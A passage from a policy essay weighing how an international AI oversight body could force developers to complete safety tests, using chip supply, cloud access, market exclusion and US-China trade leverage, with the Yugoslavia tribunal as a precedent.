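The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had no police either, yet by July 2011 none of its 161 suspects was still at large. NATO troops in Bosnia arrested some of them. Money and the prospect of joining the EU persuaded governments to hand over others. In 2006 the Union broke off talks with Serbia on an association agreement because Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb general, was still free. Serbia arrested him in May 2011 and became an official candidate for membership ten months later. Many Serbs still resented the tribunal, but their government wanted to join the EU, and the existing members controlled admission.

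The ICC's members could use their trade and aid in this way, but mostly don't. An AI body might do better for two reasons. Its members could agree in the treaty on what happens after a finding, so they would not have to muster the political will each time. A developer is also easier to put pressure on than a general or head of state. Putin can avoid arrest for the rest of his life by staying in Russia and friendly countries, whereas a company that wants to lead in AI has to keep buying chips, and most also want customers abroad.

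Advanced chips are the most obvious source of pressure. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of them. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and most of their specialized memory comes from South Korea. American law also covers many foreign products made with American technology, so Washington can stop a Taiwanese factory from supplying a Chinese customer. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed course several times. These controls slowed Chinese developers but did not stop them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on chips that Nvidia had modified to comply with the rules.

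Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could in principle refuse to supply the United States with chips or chipmaking equipment, but they seem unlikely to do so over a skipped safety test. Taiwan depends on American weapons, and the most advanced machines made by the Dutch company ASML contain a light source built in California. An embargo would also work slowly, because American data centres already hold millions of chips. It could hold back later models, but not the one that had skipped its tests.

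Cloud providers can act much faster, cutting off a customer within hours. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about 60% of the world market, so the United States again has the most control. Countries that host data centres also have some control. If an American company trained a model in Norway or the United Arab Emirates, the local authorities could inspect the building or cut its power. This would help an AI body, but the company could avoid it by keeping its riskiest work in the United States.

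### What exclusion from a market can do

Members would fully control access to their own markets. The EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia have a combined economy at least as large as the American one. They could agree to keep out any model that the body had found untested. This measure would be narrower than the trade penalties under certification and would require no power over the United States. Their customers could keep using the company's previous model.

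But a narrow exclusion protects the members without necessarily changing what the company does elsewhere. Suppose a developer earns $5 billion a month, $1 billion of it in member states. Its new model would increase sales by 10% everywhere, or $500 million a month in total. The body wants the developer to pause the model worldwide until the tests are done.

| What members exclude | Monthly cost to the company of pausing worldwide | Monthly cost of ignoring the body |
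|---|---|---|
| Only the new model | $500 million | $100 million |
| All the company's models | $500 million | $1.1 billion |

If member countries ban only the new model, the company earns more by ignoring the body and selling the model elsewhere than by pausing, even if members account for most of its sales. To make a worldwide pause more profitable, members would have to ban everything the company sells, and their own hospitals, banks and programmers would lose tools they use every day. In this example, the wider ban would work once members accounted for more than about 9% of the company's sales.

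Governments can also retaliate. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on large technology companies, most of them American, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. A larger group of countries would be harder to intimidate if they acted together. But each might wait for another to act first, as ICC members do when a president wanted by the court visits.

Exclusion would work differently against China because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Members could block a paid Chinese service. A ban on a published model could still stop cloud companies and large firms from offering it, since they have lawyers, and assets to protect, but it would do little to stop a criminal from running it on a few graphics cards.

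### Using a lever on the state that controls it

| Lever | Who controls it | Could members use it against the United States? | Could they use it against China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The United States, with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | Only if these allies defied Washington | Yes, with American help |
| Cloud services | Mostly the United States, plus the countries that host data centres | Only for data centres abroad | Only for Chinese companies that rent abroad |
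| Access to members' markets | Each member | Yes, at the risk of tariffs | Yes for paid services, hardly for published weights |
| Payments in dollars | The United States | No | Yes, with American help and at great cost |
| Rare earths, which chip factories and many other industries need | Mainly China | Yes, with Chinese help | No |

If the United States and China did not join, the body's only enforcement power of its own would be restricting access to its members' markets, which is still more than the ICC has ever had. It could probably make a French or Canadian company obey, because the company's home market would be at stake, and it could protect members from some of what American companies sell. It could do little about a developer that cared mainly about the American market.

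The United States and China have stronger leverage over each other. In October 2025, China announced sweeping controls on rare earth exports, and Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Within weeks, both governments had agreed to suspend their newest measures for a year. Each had shown that it could badly hurt the other, and both preferred to stop. If they ever signed an AI agreement, this mutual dependence would guarantee compliance better than any international court could, but it would protect other countries only when their interests matched those of Washington or Beijing.

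When a company keeps a model for its own research, the only ways to restrict it are through chips, electricity and data centres. The US government controls all three for an American company working in America, but the international body would have stepped in because that same government failed to enforce the rules.
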